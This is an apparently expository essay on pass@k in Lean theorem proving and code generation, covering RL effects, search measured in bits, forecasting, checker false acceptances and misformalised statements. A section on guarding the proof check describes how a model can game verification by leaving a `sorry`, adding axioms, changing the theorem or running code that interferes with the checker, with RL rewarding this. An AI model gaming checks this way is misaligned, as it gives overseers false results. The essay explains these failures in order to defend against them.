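A little outside help has a larger effect on pass@k than reinforcement learning alone. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed. They showed the model a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond its limit, continued with reinforcement learning, and did this three times. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5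 points. The result agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding about learning from a stronger model.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows what a model can solve, then expands it if training continues long enough. In the table above, the losses only grew with training, but 450 steps may be too few to test this idea.

### Agents, model size and temperature

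Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found a class of tasks where the trained model pulls ahead as k grows. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use a tool, here a text search, for up to T rounds. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions and gave each version 64 attempts at each of 100 problems per type, with T = 5 for the two types that allowed searching.

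| Type of problem | Base model solved | Trained model solved | Newly solved | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The last type includes questions such as what nationality a film's director is, where the model has to identify the director first. On these, the base model was slightly ahead at one attempt, 36.3% to 33.5%. The curves crossed near k = 4, and the trained model's lead was largest at k = 64. This reverses the pattern Yue and colleagues reported.

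The numbers are small, however. Only one of the two models solved each of the six problems on which they differed. If training had no effect and either model was equally likely to be the one that solved each problem, a split of 5 to 1 or wider would occur 22% of the time. The contrast is stronger with a third model, which learned from expert demonstrations on the same 200 questions and solved 73. The reinforcement-learning model solved nine problems that the third model missed, and missed only one that the third model solved.

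Zhai and colleagues describe the five new problems as ones the base model couldn't solve at any budget. But they explain the improvement by their finding that training shifted probability towards strategies the base model already used, which suggests that the base model's p on those problems was small but not zero.

The shape of the curves also depends on the model and the settings. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models of two sizes on six kinds of reasoning task. On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model's curve crossed its base model's at k = 64, but the 32-billion-parameter pair's curves never crossed. On logic puzzles that are probably rare in the models' original training data, both trained models stayed ahead of their base models.

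Sampling at a higher temperature, or discarding fewer of the unlikely tokens, raised the trained models' pass@k at large k. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, which helped slightly but didn't close the gap with the base model. Cheng and colleagues call pass@k an informative but not exhaustive indicator. One good reason for that caution is that pass@k depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

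The number of attempts a base model needs to match a trained one also depends on proof length. Suppose the trained model gets each step of a proof right 90% of the time and the base model 60%. On a one-step proof, the base model needs about 2.5 attempts to match the trained model's success rate on one attempt. On a ten-step proof it needs about 71, and on a twenty-step proof about 3,500. A base model that catches up within a few hundred attempts on short competition problems may therefore still be far behind on long Lean proofs at any practical number of attempts.

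### Attempts without limit

Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. This definition fails for language models, because they give every token a probability above zero at every position, and so give some probability to every proof that fits within their length limit. With unlimited attempts, a model would prove every theorem that has such a proof. A program that picks tokens uniformly at random would do the same, so by this definition the two are equally capable.

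Yue and colleagues accept that random tokens would succeed at an astronomically large k, and reply that their base models succeed at realistic values, 128 or 1,024. The reply is sensible, but it substitutes a sampling budget for the limit of ability, so they measure the share of problems that a model solves with probability above roughly 1/k per sample.

Most of these experiments discard unlikely tokens, which can make p exactly zero, because a proof that needs a discarded token will never appear. This limit comes from a sampling setting that anyone can change.

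*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model can't create successes where the starting model's p is exactly zero. With full sampling, no provable theorem of reasonable length has p = 0, so this result rarely applies. The practical obstacle is that, in the usual training, the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt in the group fails.

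### Counting the search in bits

The quantity log2(1/p), where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, describes both the model's part and the search's part in a proof. It is the number of bits of selection that the checker has to supply. A theorem with p = 1/8,192 needs 13 bits, because the checker has to pick one proof out of about 8,192 candidates, and 8,192 is 2^13. A theorem that the model proves every time needs none. A budget of k whole-proof attempts supplies log2(k) bits, so 32 attempts supply 5 and 8,192 supply 13. For small p, the chance of success depends only on the difference between the bits supplied and the bits needed.

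| Bits supplied minus bits needed | Chance of a proof |
|---|---|
| −5 | 3% |
| −3 | 12% |
| −1 | 39% |
| 0 | 63% |
| +1 | 86% |
| +2 | 98% |

A more able model leaves fewer bits of selection to the checker. GPT-f's one-line proof of ab ≤ 1, with its three hints, might take 25 tokens. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need about 415 bits of selection to write that line, while a prover that succeeds in one attempt out of 100 needs log₂ 100, or about 6.6. With unlimited k, both would eventually find the proof and have the same pass@k, so counting bits is a better way to compare their ability.

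The same idea shows more clearly what reinforcement learning changed. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the table estimates how many attempts the base model needs to match each score of the version trained with ordinary GRPO. The estimates come from interpolating between attempt budgets in the pass@k scores of Chen, Zheng and colleagues.

| Attempts by the trained model | Equivalent base-model attempts, MATH500 | Equivalent base-model attempts, 2025 AIME |
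|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | about 2 |
| 16 | about 8 | about 16 |
| 256 | about 40 | about 160 |

At k = 1, training saved about one bit, even though pass@1 on MATH500 rose from 64.5% to 77.5%. At k = 256, it added 2.7 bits on MATH500. The AIME figure at k = 256 depends on a difference of two problems out of 30, so it could be noise. These figures are averages over each benchmark, and training may have saved many bits on some problems and added bits on others.

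The number of bits doesn't measure what a search costs. The earlier 20-step proof, with a 50% chance at each step, needs 20 bits whether the prover samples a million whole attempts or checks about 40 tactics one at a time. Lean's error messages also contain more information than a plain rejection, so log2(k) is a fair measure of the search only when the checker just accepts or rejects finished proofs. For other systems, money is the more practical unit.

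### What blind search can prove

Some theorems need so little selection among tactics that a program can prove them without a learned model. Zheng and colleagues used the tidy baseline to measure how many of the theorems in miniF2F are like this. The baseline runs a best-first search that tries the same 17 tactics in a fixed order of priority at every proof state. Four of these are powerful general tactics, including `linarith` and `nlinarith`. One iteration means trying the whole list on one state.

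| Iterations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems proved, of 244 | 23 | 29 | 41 | 44 | 44 | 43 | 44 | 44 |

The dip at 32 comes from time limits on individual tactics. The program found all its proofs within eight iterations, or at most 136 tactics per theorem. With the same limit of 128 states and 16 tactics per state, GPT-f proved about 60 theorems in one search. Blind search therefore proved nearly three quarters as many theorems as GPT-f, the best language model of 2021, though not necessarily the same ones.

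The program's flat curve shows a real limit, unlike a language model's plateau. Its list contains `nlinarith` only without hints, so it can never prove ab ≤ 1, and its p for that theorem is exactly zero. Repeating the search doesn't help because the program makes the same choices every time.

Blind search proves 18% of miniF2F, which sets a floor for interpreting scores on this easy benchmark. Current open provers solve around 90% of it, so the floor explains little of their scores. It still matters for any new benchmark of short theorems, where a high pass@1 may mostly reflect the strength of the built-in tactics. Blind search's proofs averaged only 1.8 tactics, so it should prove far fewer theorems on a benchmark like PutnamBench.

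### What zero successes show

If n attempts at a theorem all fail, the success rate p of a single attempt is probably below 3/n, because the chance of n failures, (1 − p)^n, is less than 5% for any larger p.

| Failures in a row | p is probably below | Bits needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% | 3.5 |
| 64 | 4.6% | 4.5 |
| 256 | 1.2% | 6.4 |
| 8,192 | 0.037% | 11.4 |

The last column gives only a minimum, because failures alone can't establish a maximum. A theorem still unproved after 8,192 attempts may need 14 bits, in which case four times as many attempts would probably prove it, or it may need 400. Only a proof that the statement is false or unprovable would show that no number of attempts is enough.

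Papers often claim more than pass@k results show. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) gave a model that reads images up to 512 attempts at mazes, and its score on the harder ones stayed at exactly 0%. The paper concludes that no sampling budget would produce a valid solution. But 512 failures on one maze show only that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is probably below 0.6%. After reinforcement learning, the model solved about 10% of a class of mazes on which it had consistently failed. That large improvement would be just as impressive if the original p had been one in a million rather than zero.

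A zero on a whole benchmark is more informative than a zero on one theorem. The zero scores on FATE-X in 2025 came from 64 attempts at each of its 100 theorems. If a model's success rates on those theorems add up to P, the chance that it proves none of them is at most e^(−64P). P was therefore probably below 4.7%, and the average p below 0.05%. The limit for a single theorem is nearly the same, 4.6%, so one theorem could have had a success rate near that, but probably not several.

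How likely more attempts are to prove a theorem depends on what the other theorems are like. Suppose a prover fails eight times. If every value of p was equally likely beforehand, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues assume when they weight problems for training, the chance that at least one of another 256 attempts succeeds is 97%. With the Beta spread from the earlier example, where the average p is 10%, the chance is 79%. Both figures would be far too high for PutnamBench, where Pythagoras-Prover's larger model leaves 86% of the problems unsolved after 2,048 attempts. A useful forecast has to estimate the spread of p from the benchmark itself.

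### Predicting pass@k from a small sample

Kazdan and colleagues do this with a beta-binomial model. Measuring pass@8192 directly on 244 theorems takes two million attempts. Their method forecasts it from far fewer:

1. Make some attempts at each problem and record the number of attempts, n, and of successes, m.
2. Assume that the problems' success rates follow a Beta distribution with unknown parameters a and b. The probability of m successes in n attempts is then C(n, m) × B(a + m, b + n − m) / B(a, b).
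3. Multiply these probabilities over all problems, and find the a and b that make the product largest.
4. Predict pass@k as 1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b).

This calculation counts a problem with no successes as n failures, which is evidence of a small p, so there is no need to decide whether p is zero. Older methods handled this badly. Many researchers extended a straight line on a log-log plot of pass@k against k, which often led to predictions above 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues binned the estimated success rates and fitted a Beta distribution to the bins, which put too many problems near zero and made forecasts at large k consistently too low.

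The method also divides its attempts unevenly. It always picks a problem with the fewest successes so far and, among those, one with the fewest attempts. Easy problems get no more attempts after their first success, and the rest go to unsolved problems. With 100 theorems from the Beta example and 3,200 attempts, an equal split gives each theorem 32 attempts. The uneven rule makes about 90 attempts at each of the roughly 21 theorems that remain unsolved.

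This is sensible because, as shown earlier, pass@k at large k depends almost entirely on problems with small p. For a simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues prove that the ideal number of attempts at a problem is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)). That number is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 0.006% for k = 8,192. Nobody knows p in advance, so their rule only approximates the ideal.

They tested the method on coding problems, ordinary-language mathematics and jailbreak attempts, using 10,000 recorded attempts per problem as the true answer. With at most 10,000 attempts in total across 100 to 200 problems, it predicted pass@k up to k = 10,000 at least as well as the older methods in every comparison. The benefit of the uneven sampling alone was hard to isolate on the real data, but clear in simulations with many easy problems and a few very hard ones.

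For a Lean benchmark, the forecast would need a cap on pass@k, which Levi's factor would provide. A Beta distribution gives no probability to p being exactly zero, so the forecast always climbs towards 100%. If 5% of the statements are false, pass@k can't exceed 95%, and the forecast will eventually be too high. With a small sample, though, a false statement can hardly be distinguished from a very hard one.

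### Reading pass@1, pass@32 and pass@8192

Pass@1 is the average of p, the probability that a single attempt proves a given theorem, and this holds without any assumptions. A theorem needs log2(1/p) bits from the checker. Pass@32 is roughly the share of theorems that need fewer than 5.5 bits, and pass@8192 is roughly the share that need fewer than 13.5.

On an easy set, pass@1 mostly measures how reliably the model proves theorems well within its reach, after allowing for blind search. A rise between pass@1 and pass@32 comes from theorems the model proves only some of the time. The larger Goedel-Prover-V2 model went from 88.1% of miniF2F at pass@32 to 92.2% at pass@8192, so 256 times as many samples (eight more bits of search) added ten theorems. Nearly all the theorems it can prove there take few samples. The 19 theorems it left unproved need many more samples or a different model, and some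 of their statements may be wrong.

On a hard set, the same pass@1 can come from a model that always proves a few theorems and never proves the rest, or from one that has a small chance of proving each theorem. If pass@1 is 3%, pass@32 is also 3% in the first case and 62% in the second. Even if pass@32 is zero, pass@k can still rise a lot at larger k. If pass@8192 is much higher than pass@32, the model can write those additional proofs, but it is unlikely to do so in a few attempts, and the checker has to select them from many samples.

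Models should be compared at the same number of attempts, k. If their pass@k curves cross, which model is better depends on k. If one model stays ahead, the number of extra attempts the other needs to match it measures how much search the better model replaces. On miniF2F, Kimina-Prover Preview solved 80.7% of problems with 8,192 attempts per problem, fewer than the larger Goedel-Prover-V2 model solved with 32. Since 256 times as many attempts didn't close that gap, it is reasonable to call it a difference in ability.

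## When a proof that passes the checker is a correct answer

Pass@k measures correct answers only if the checker rejects wrong ones. Lean is very good at rejecting invalid proofs, but it can't check whether the theorem statement means what a mathematician or programmer intended. At large sampling budgets, errors in the statement matter most on the hardest problems.

### Picking an answer without a checker

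Without a checker, extra samples produce right answers that nobody can pick out. When Brown and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 128 MATH problems, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 79.8% at 100 samples to 95.3% at 10,000. These figures are slightly lower than those given earlier, which come from another count of the same experiment.

Anyone who doesn't already know the answers has to choose one sample. Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer, taking the answer scored highest by a reward model (a second model trained to rate answers), and holding a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range of samples, the share of problems where the chosen answer was correct rose from 38.7% to 39.8%. At 10,000 samples, the model had written a right answer to about 122 of the 128 problems, but the chosen answer was right for only about 51.

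Voting stops improving because the proportions of right and wrong answers settle. If 1% of samples are right and 20% share the same wrong answer, 10,000 samples contain about 100 right answers and 2,000 copies of the wrong one, and more samples do not change that ratio. Reward models, by contrast, can favour superficial features such as length or formatting, as Xia, Qin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning*.

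Lean avoids this problem, as explained earlier, but only if it almost never accepts a wrong proof.

### Why a small flaw matters on hard problems

Suppose each attempt at a problem has probability p of being correct and accepted, and probability e of being wrong and accepted anyway. The chance that the checker rejects the first j − 1 attempts and then accepts a correct one is (1 − p − e)^(j−1) × p. Adding this up over every j gives the chance that the first accepted answer is right:

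p / (p + e).

The table uses e = 0.0001, or one false acceptance in 10,000 attempts.

| p | First accepted answer is right | Any acceptance in 32 attempts | Any acceptance in 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.95% | 99.9% | about 100% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 27.7% | about 100% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 0.64% | 80.6% |
| 0.001% | 9.1% | 0.35% | 59.4% |
| 0 | never | 0.32% | 55.9% |

A flaw that is harmless on easy problems therefore dominates the results on hard ones. It has little effect with 32 attempts, because the checker accepts almost no proofs of the hard problems, right or wrong. With 8,192 attempts, it causes more than half of the problems the model can't solve to be counted as solved.

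On a hypothetical benchmark where half the problems have p = 20% and the other half have p = 0.001%, going from 32 to 8,192 attempts raises the measured pass rate from 50% to 80%. The share of problems whose first accepted answer is correct rises only from 50% to 53%, so about 27 of the 30 points gained come from problems whose first accepted answer is wrong.

e = 0.0001 corresponds to about 13.3 bits of search, as measured earlier. When a problem needs more bits than that, the first accepted answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

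### Code that passes its tests

The best measurements of this effect come from software, because the usual checker is a set of tests that covers only some inputs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used two collections of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, for which other researchers had written much larger sets of hidden tests. It accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the larger sets to find which of those were wrong. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. An accepted program converted every number to a whole number, and the original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers.

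Weaker models wrote more of these false positives. For several models, accuracy among the programs that passed the original tests was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. Even unlimited resampling can't bring such a model up to that accuracy, because too many of its accepted programs are wrong.

The false-positive rate also rose with the number of attempts, although the samples are independent. Easy tasks get an accepted program within a few attempts, which leaves mostly hard tasks, where false positives are more common. The paper includes a simplified model with values from Llama 3.1 8B. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with 87% of samples correct, and the rest as hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If p is the chance that a sample is correct and e is the chance that it is wrong but accepted, an accepted program is correct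 with probability p/(p + e). This is 96% on an easy task and 37% on a hard one.

When nobody knows in advance which tasks are hard, a proof that the checker accepts on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. This falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third.

Stopping early can therefore be better than continuing, even if samples are free. Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program as +1, no program as 0, and a false positive as a negative number. When the penalty for a false positive was four times the reward for a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was to make no attempts. False positives rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

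Rejecting a correct answer does much less damage than accepting a wrong one. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to competitive programming problems against the official tests, and for 35 of 122 problems some of those solutions failed. A false rejection lowers p, so success takes more attempts, but it doesn't cause a wrong answer to be accepted. Rejecting a correct Lean proof because it exceeds a time limit has the same effect.

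### Guarding the proof check

Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers that never accept a wrong answer. This is a fair description of Lean's kernel, apart from possible bugs, but an automated evaluation involves more than the kernel. A submission can leave a `sorry` in a supporting lemma, add an axiom that assumes what it should prove, or change the theorem. Lean files can also run code during compilation that interferes with the checking environment. A model can do these things unintentionally, since thousands of attempts will include some odd ones, and reinforcement learning will make those more common if training rewards them.

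Two open tools close most of these gaps by comparing a submission with a trusted copy of the original theorem. The table is based on their descriptions on Reservoir, Lean's package index.

| | Reservoir's *SafeVerify* | Reservoir's *Comparator* |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | runs every declaration in the file through the kernel again | does the same, and can add a second, separately written kernel |
| Theorem | requires the same name, kind and type as the original | requires the same statement, including every definition it uses |
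| Axioms | allows only Lean's three standard ones | allows only those on the user's list, normally the same three |
| Untrusted code | leaves safe compilation to the user | compiles the submission in a sandbox |

The three standard axioms are ordinary principles of classical mathematics, including the axiom of choice, and almost all of Mathlib depends on them.

Comparator's guarantee holds only if the user controls the original file and everything it imports, has not compiled the submission beforehand, and trusts the sandbox and the kernel. Adding the second kernel reduces the trust needed in either one, because a false proof must then get past both. If the second check catches 99% of the first one's false acceptances, e in the earlier example falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001, and an accepted proof of a theorem with p = 0.001% becomes 91% likely to be right instead of 9%.

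Stricter checking can change published results. Moalla and colleagues re-examined proofs from their runs of Requena and colleagues' minimal agent and removed 35 accepted proofs, across nine runs, that used `native_decide`. This tactic settles a calculation by running compiled code and accepting the output, so the kernel never checks the calculation. The 35 theorems may well be true, but their proofs depend on the compiler being correct as well as the kernel.

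Neither tool can fully check a problem that asks for an answer as well as a proof, because the solver has to fill in a definition. Reservoir's page gives the example of a challenge to decide the Riemann hypothesis, where the solver must supply a statement X and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to X. The intended X is "true" or "false", but a solver can define X as the hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. This passes every check, so Comparator's instructions call for another reviewer, possibly a person, whenever the solver supplies a definition.

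### Theorems that say something else

A misformalisation is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the intended mathematical statement, so even a flawless proof of it is a wrong answer.

Some misformalisations come from Lean's conventions. Every function in Lean must return a value, so division by zero is defined to give zero. Lean therefore accepts a proof that some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, using x = 0, although the statement is false in ordinary mathematics.

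```lean
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

*ProofVMM* (2026), an audit of Lean proofs, lists these silent default values among the errors it found. Other errors come from contradictory assumptions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a theorem about an integer that is both less than zero and greater than zero. No such integer exists, so any conclusion follows and the theorem is vacuous.

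Moalla and colleagues found misformalisations in Formal Conjectures when h1 produced short disproofs of statements that were supposed to be open problems. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture for smooth four-dimensional spaces. The formal statement left out the condition that the space is Hausdorff, meaning that any two different points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Non-Hausdorff counterexamples make the formal statement false, but the real problem is still open. The paper lists several other defects.

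| Target | What was wrong with the formal statement |
|---|---|
| Erdős 507 | It allowed negative triangle areas and repeated corners, although the problem concerns the smallest area among three distinct points. |
| Green 16 | It asked for one number as the answer for every N, although the answer depends on N. |
| Erdős 566 and 567 | It counted the edges of a graph where the source counts vertices. |
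| Written on the Wall II, 100 | It measured the graph itself instead of its complement, which has an edge wherever the graph has none. |

Most of these have since been corrected. The graph conjecture in the last row is one of the eight open problems that h1 settled. h1 proved this conjecture and another of the eight only after the researchers had repaired the statements.

A misformalised statement that is easy to prove is worse than one that is easy to disprove, because the proof can be mistaken for a solution to the original problem. A short disproof of a famous conjecture makes people check the statement.

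More samples don't help here, because the error is in the theorem statement and every attempt uses the same statement. Suppose 2% of the statements in a collection are provable only because of such errors, and a prover proves all of those. If it also proves 90% of the sound statements, about 2% of its accepted proofs are worthless. If it proves 5% of the sound statements, 29% are worthless, and if it proves 0.5%, 80% are. A collection with few enough errors to measure progress on school problems can therefore have too many to support claims about open ones.

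Provers also help find such errors. The checkers in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* search small values, such as integers from −10 to 10, for counterexamples, and try to prove that a theorem's assumptions contradict each other. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), agents translated a textbook into Lean. Statements with counterexamples were reviewed against the book instead of being given more proof attempts. The project catalogued 13 classes of unfaithful translation from work it had first accepted and later undone.

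*The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a more demanding test. The formal proof of this geometry result originally assumed several theorems from the literature, and a single false assumption could have made the main theorem worthless. The researchers had an agent running GPT-6 Astra search for several hours for a proof of a stronger result than they thought reachable, since success would have pointed to a contradiction in the assumptions. The agent's failure to find one was reassuring but didn't guarantee that the assumptions were sound, and the agent did find wrong claims in two of the literature sources. The researchers then replaced assumptions with formal proofs one at a time.

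A correct proof of a correct statement can also be irrelevant to the target theorem. *ProofVMM* describes a contribution to an open project that contained 21 auxiliary theorems. The kernel accepted all of them, but none supported the target theorem. The agent had spent several turns on lemmas that treated 1,152 as the number of input vectors before it looked at the project's own file, where 1,152 is the number of coefficients of a polynomial.

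### Letting a model write the statement

Research results usually start in ordinary language, so someone has to translate the theorem into a formal statement before a prover can start. In *AIProver* (2026), Lean checks that the formal statement is well formed and that the proof proves it, while a judge has to decide whether the statement matches the source, which no program can settle in general.

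In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how often models translate theorems correctly. Their system translated 143 theorems from recent theoretical computer science papers, and they used a separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge whether each translation kept the original meaning.

| Model inside Turing Agent | Lean accepts the statement | Statement is also faithful |
|---|---|---|
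| GLM-5.3 | 139 (97.2%) | 82 (57.3%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 142 (99.3%) | 88 (61.5%) |

About 40% of the statements Lean accepted were wrong translations. Turing Agent compares each statement with the source before returning it, but this check evidently missed many errors. Claude Code, the strongest alternative in the test, did worse with the same two models, at 40.6% and 29.4%. These rates are approximate because the judge is also a model and can wrongly accept or reject a translation.

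Proving was easier than translating in these tests. Turing Agent proved about 83% of a different set of 248 theorems, whose formal statements were given, with one run per theorem. The comparison is rough because the theorems differ and the prover could use lemmas from each project, but it suggests that heavy sampling of proofs can't make up for a weak translation.

Sampling translations isn't an easy remedy either. In *DRIFT*, Zhang, Borchert and colleagues (2025) had models translate 374 textbook theorems from ProofNet, then used an automatic tool to try to prove that each translation and a reference translation imply each other. The tool misses some correct translations because it sometimes fails to find a proof that exists.

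| Translator, with DRIFT | Well formed, 1 sample | Well formed, 10 samples | Matches the reference, 1 sample | Matches the reference, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 77.0% | 17.4% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 72.7% | 79.4% | 18.2% | 20.6% |
| Goedel-V2-8B | 40.4% | 85.0% | 8.6% | 59.4% |

With GPT-4.1, nine extra samples gave 79 more theorems a well-formed translation but gave only 17 more a matching one. Lean's error messages concern whether a translation is well-formed, so filtering with Lean mostly improves form.

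Goedel-V2-8B is an exception, matching the reference translation on seven times as many theorems with ten samples as with one. But finding those matches required the reference, and a new theorem has none. Someone with only Lean to filter the samples would have a correct translation among them but no way to tell which it was, as with Llama 3's answers on MATH. In the one-sample results, only about a fifth of Goedel-V2-8B's well-formed statements matched the reference.

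People therefore still review statements. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a workflow in which two reviewers other than the author must approve a statement before anyone writes its proof, and a digital fingerprint reveals any later changes to the statement. It also describes Tau Ceti, a Lean library built by AI agents, whose definitions count as untrusted until they have survived hostile review and later results have built on them. Building on a definition is a good test because a wrong definition of a group or a limit usually makes some standard theorem about it fail.

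### Specifications for programs

Program verification has the same weakness. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the statement of what the program must do. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

In *EUREKA*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a public proving service on three sets of verification tasks, using an open DeepSeek model, with Comparator as the final check.

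| Benchmark | What the prover receives | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | program and specification | 188 of 189 | 1 |
| NTP4VC | separate conditions that a correct program must satisfy | 585 of 600 | 9 |
| AlgoVeri | specification only | 77 of 77 | 0 |

The refuted VERINA task lacked a precondition, an assumption about the input that the theorem needs. Eureka's agent is told that each statement is provable and that it should keep going until it has a proof, so without a separate search for a refutation, it could have used up any budget on these ten tasks. The ten refutations cost $0.26 in total. On a set of 450 theorems about random processes, Ganguly and colleagues spent an hour trying to refute each of the 96 that Eureka hadn't proved, and refuted two.

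Refutation can find specifications that demand too much, but it misses those that demand too little, like the sorting example, because they are true and can't be refuted. The danger is greatest in tasks like AlgoVeri's, where the prover also writes the program, because heavy sampling gives it many chances to produce a useless program that meets the specification as written. The perfect score on AlgoVeri shows that all 77 programs meet their specifications, which is all Comparator can establish.

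### When more samples give reliable answers

Extra attempts turn into correct results under these conditions:

- Someone fixes the statement, with all its definitions, before the prover starts, and the prover can't edit it.
- A person who knows the subject has compared the statement with its source, and a search has tried to refute it and to derive a contradiction from its assumptions.
- If the solver has to supply an answer or a program, a reviewer checks it separately from the proof.
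- A separate program checks the final proof in a clean environment, with only the standard axioms allowed. A second kernel is worth adding for proofs that took a very large search.
- The false-acceptance rate e is far below the success rate p on the hardest problem that counts. For an accepted answer to be right 95% of the time, e must be at most p/19.

The last condition becomes strict at large budgets. A theorem that takes about 8,192 attempts has p of roughly 0.012%, so e must be below about 0.0006%. A direct test is to run the prover on statements that are certainly false and count how many proofs the checker accepts. Showing with 95% confidence that e is that low would take about 470,000 attempts with no acceptances.
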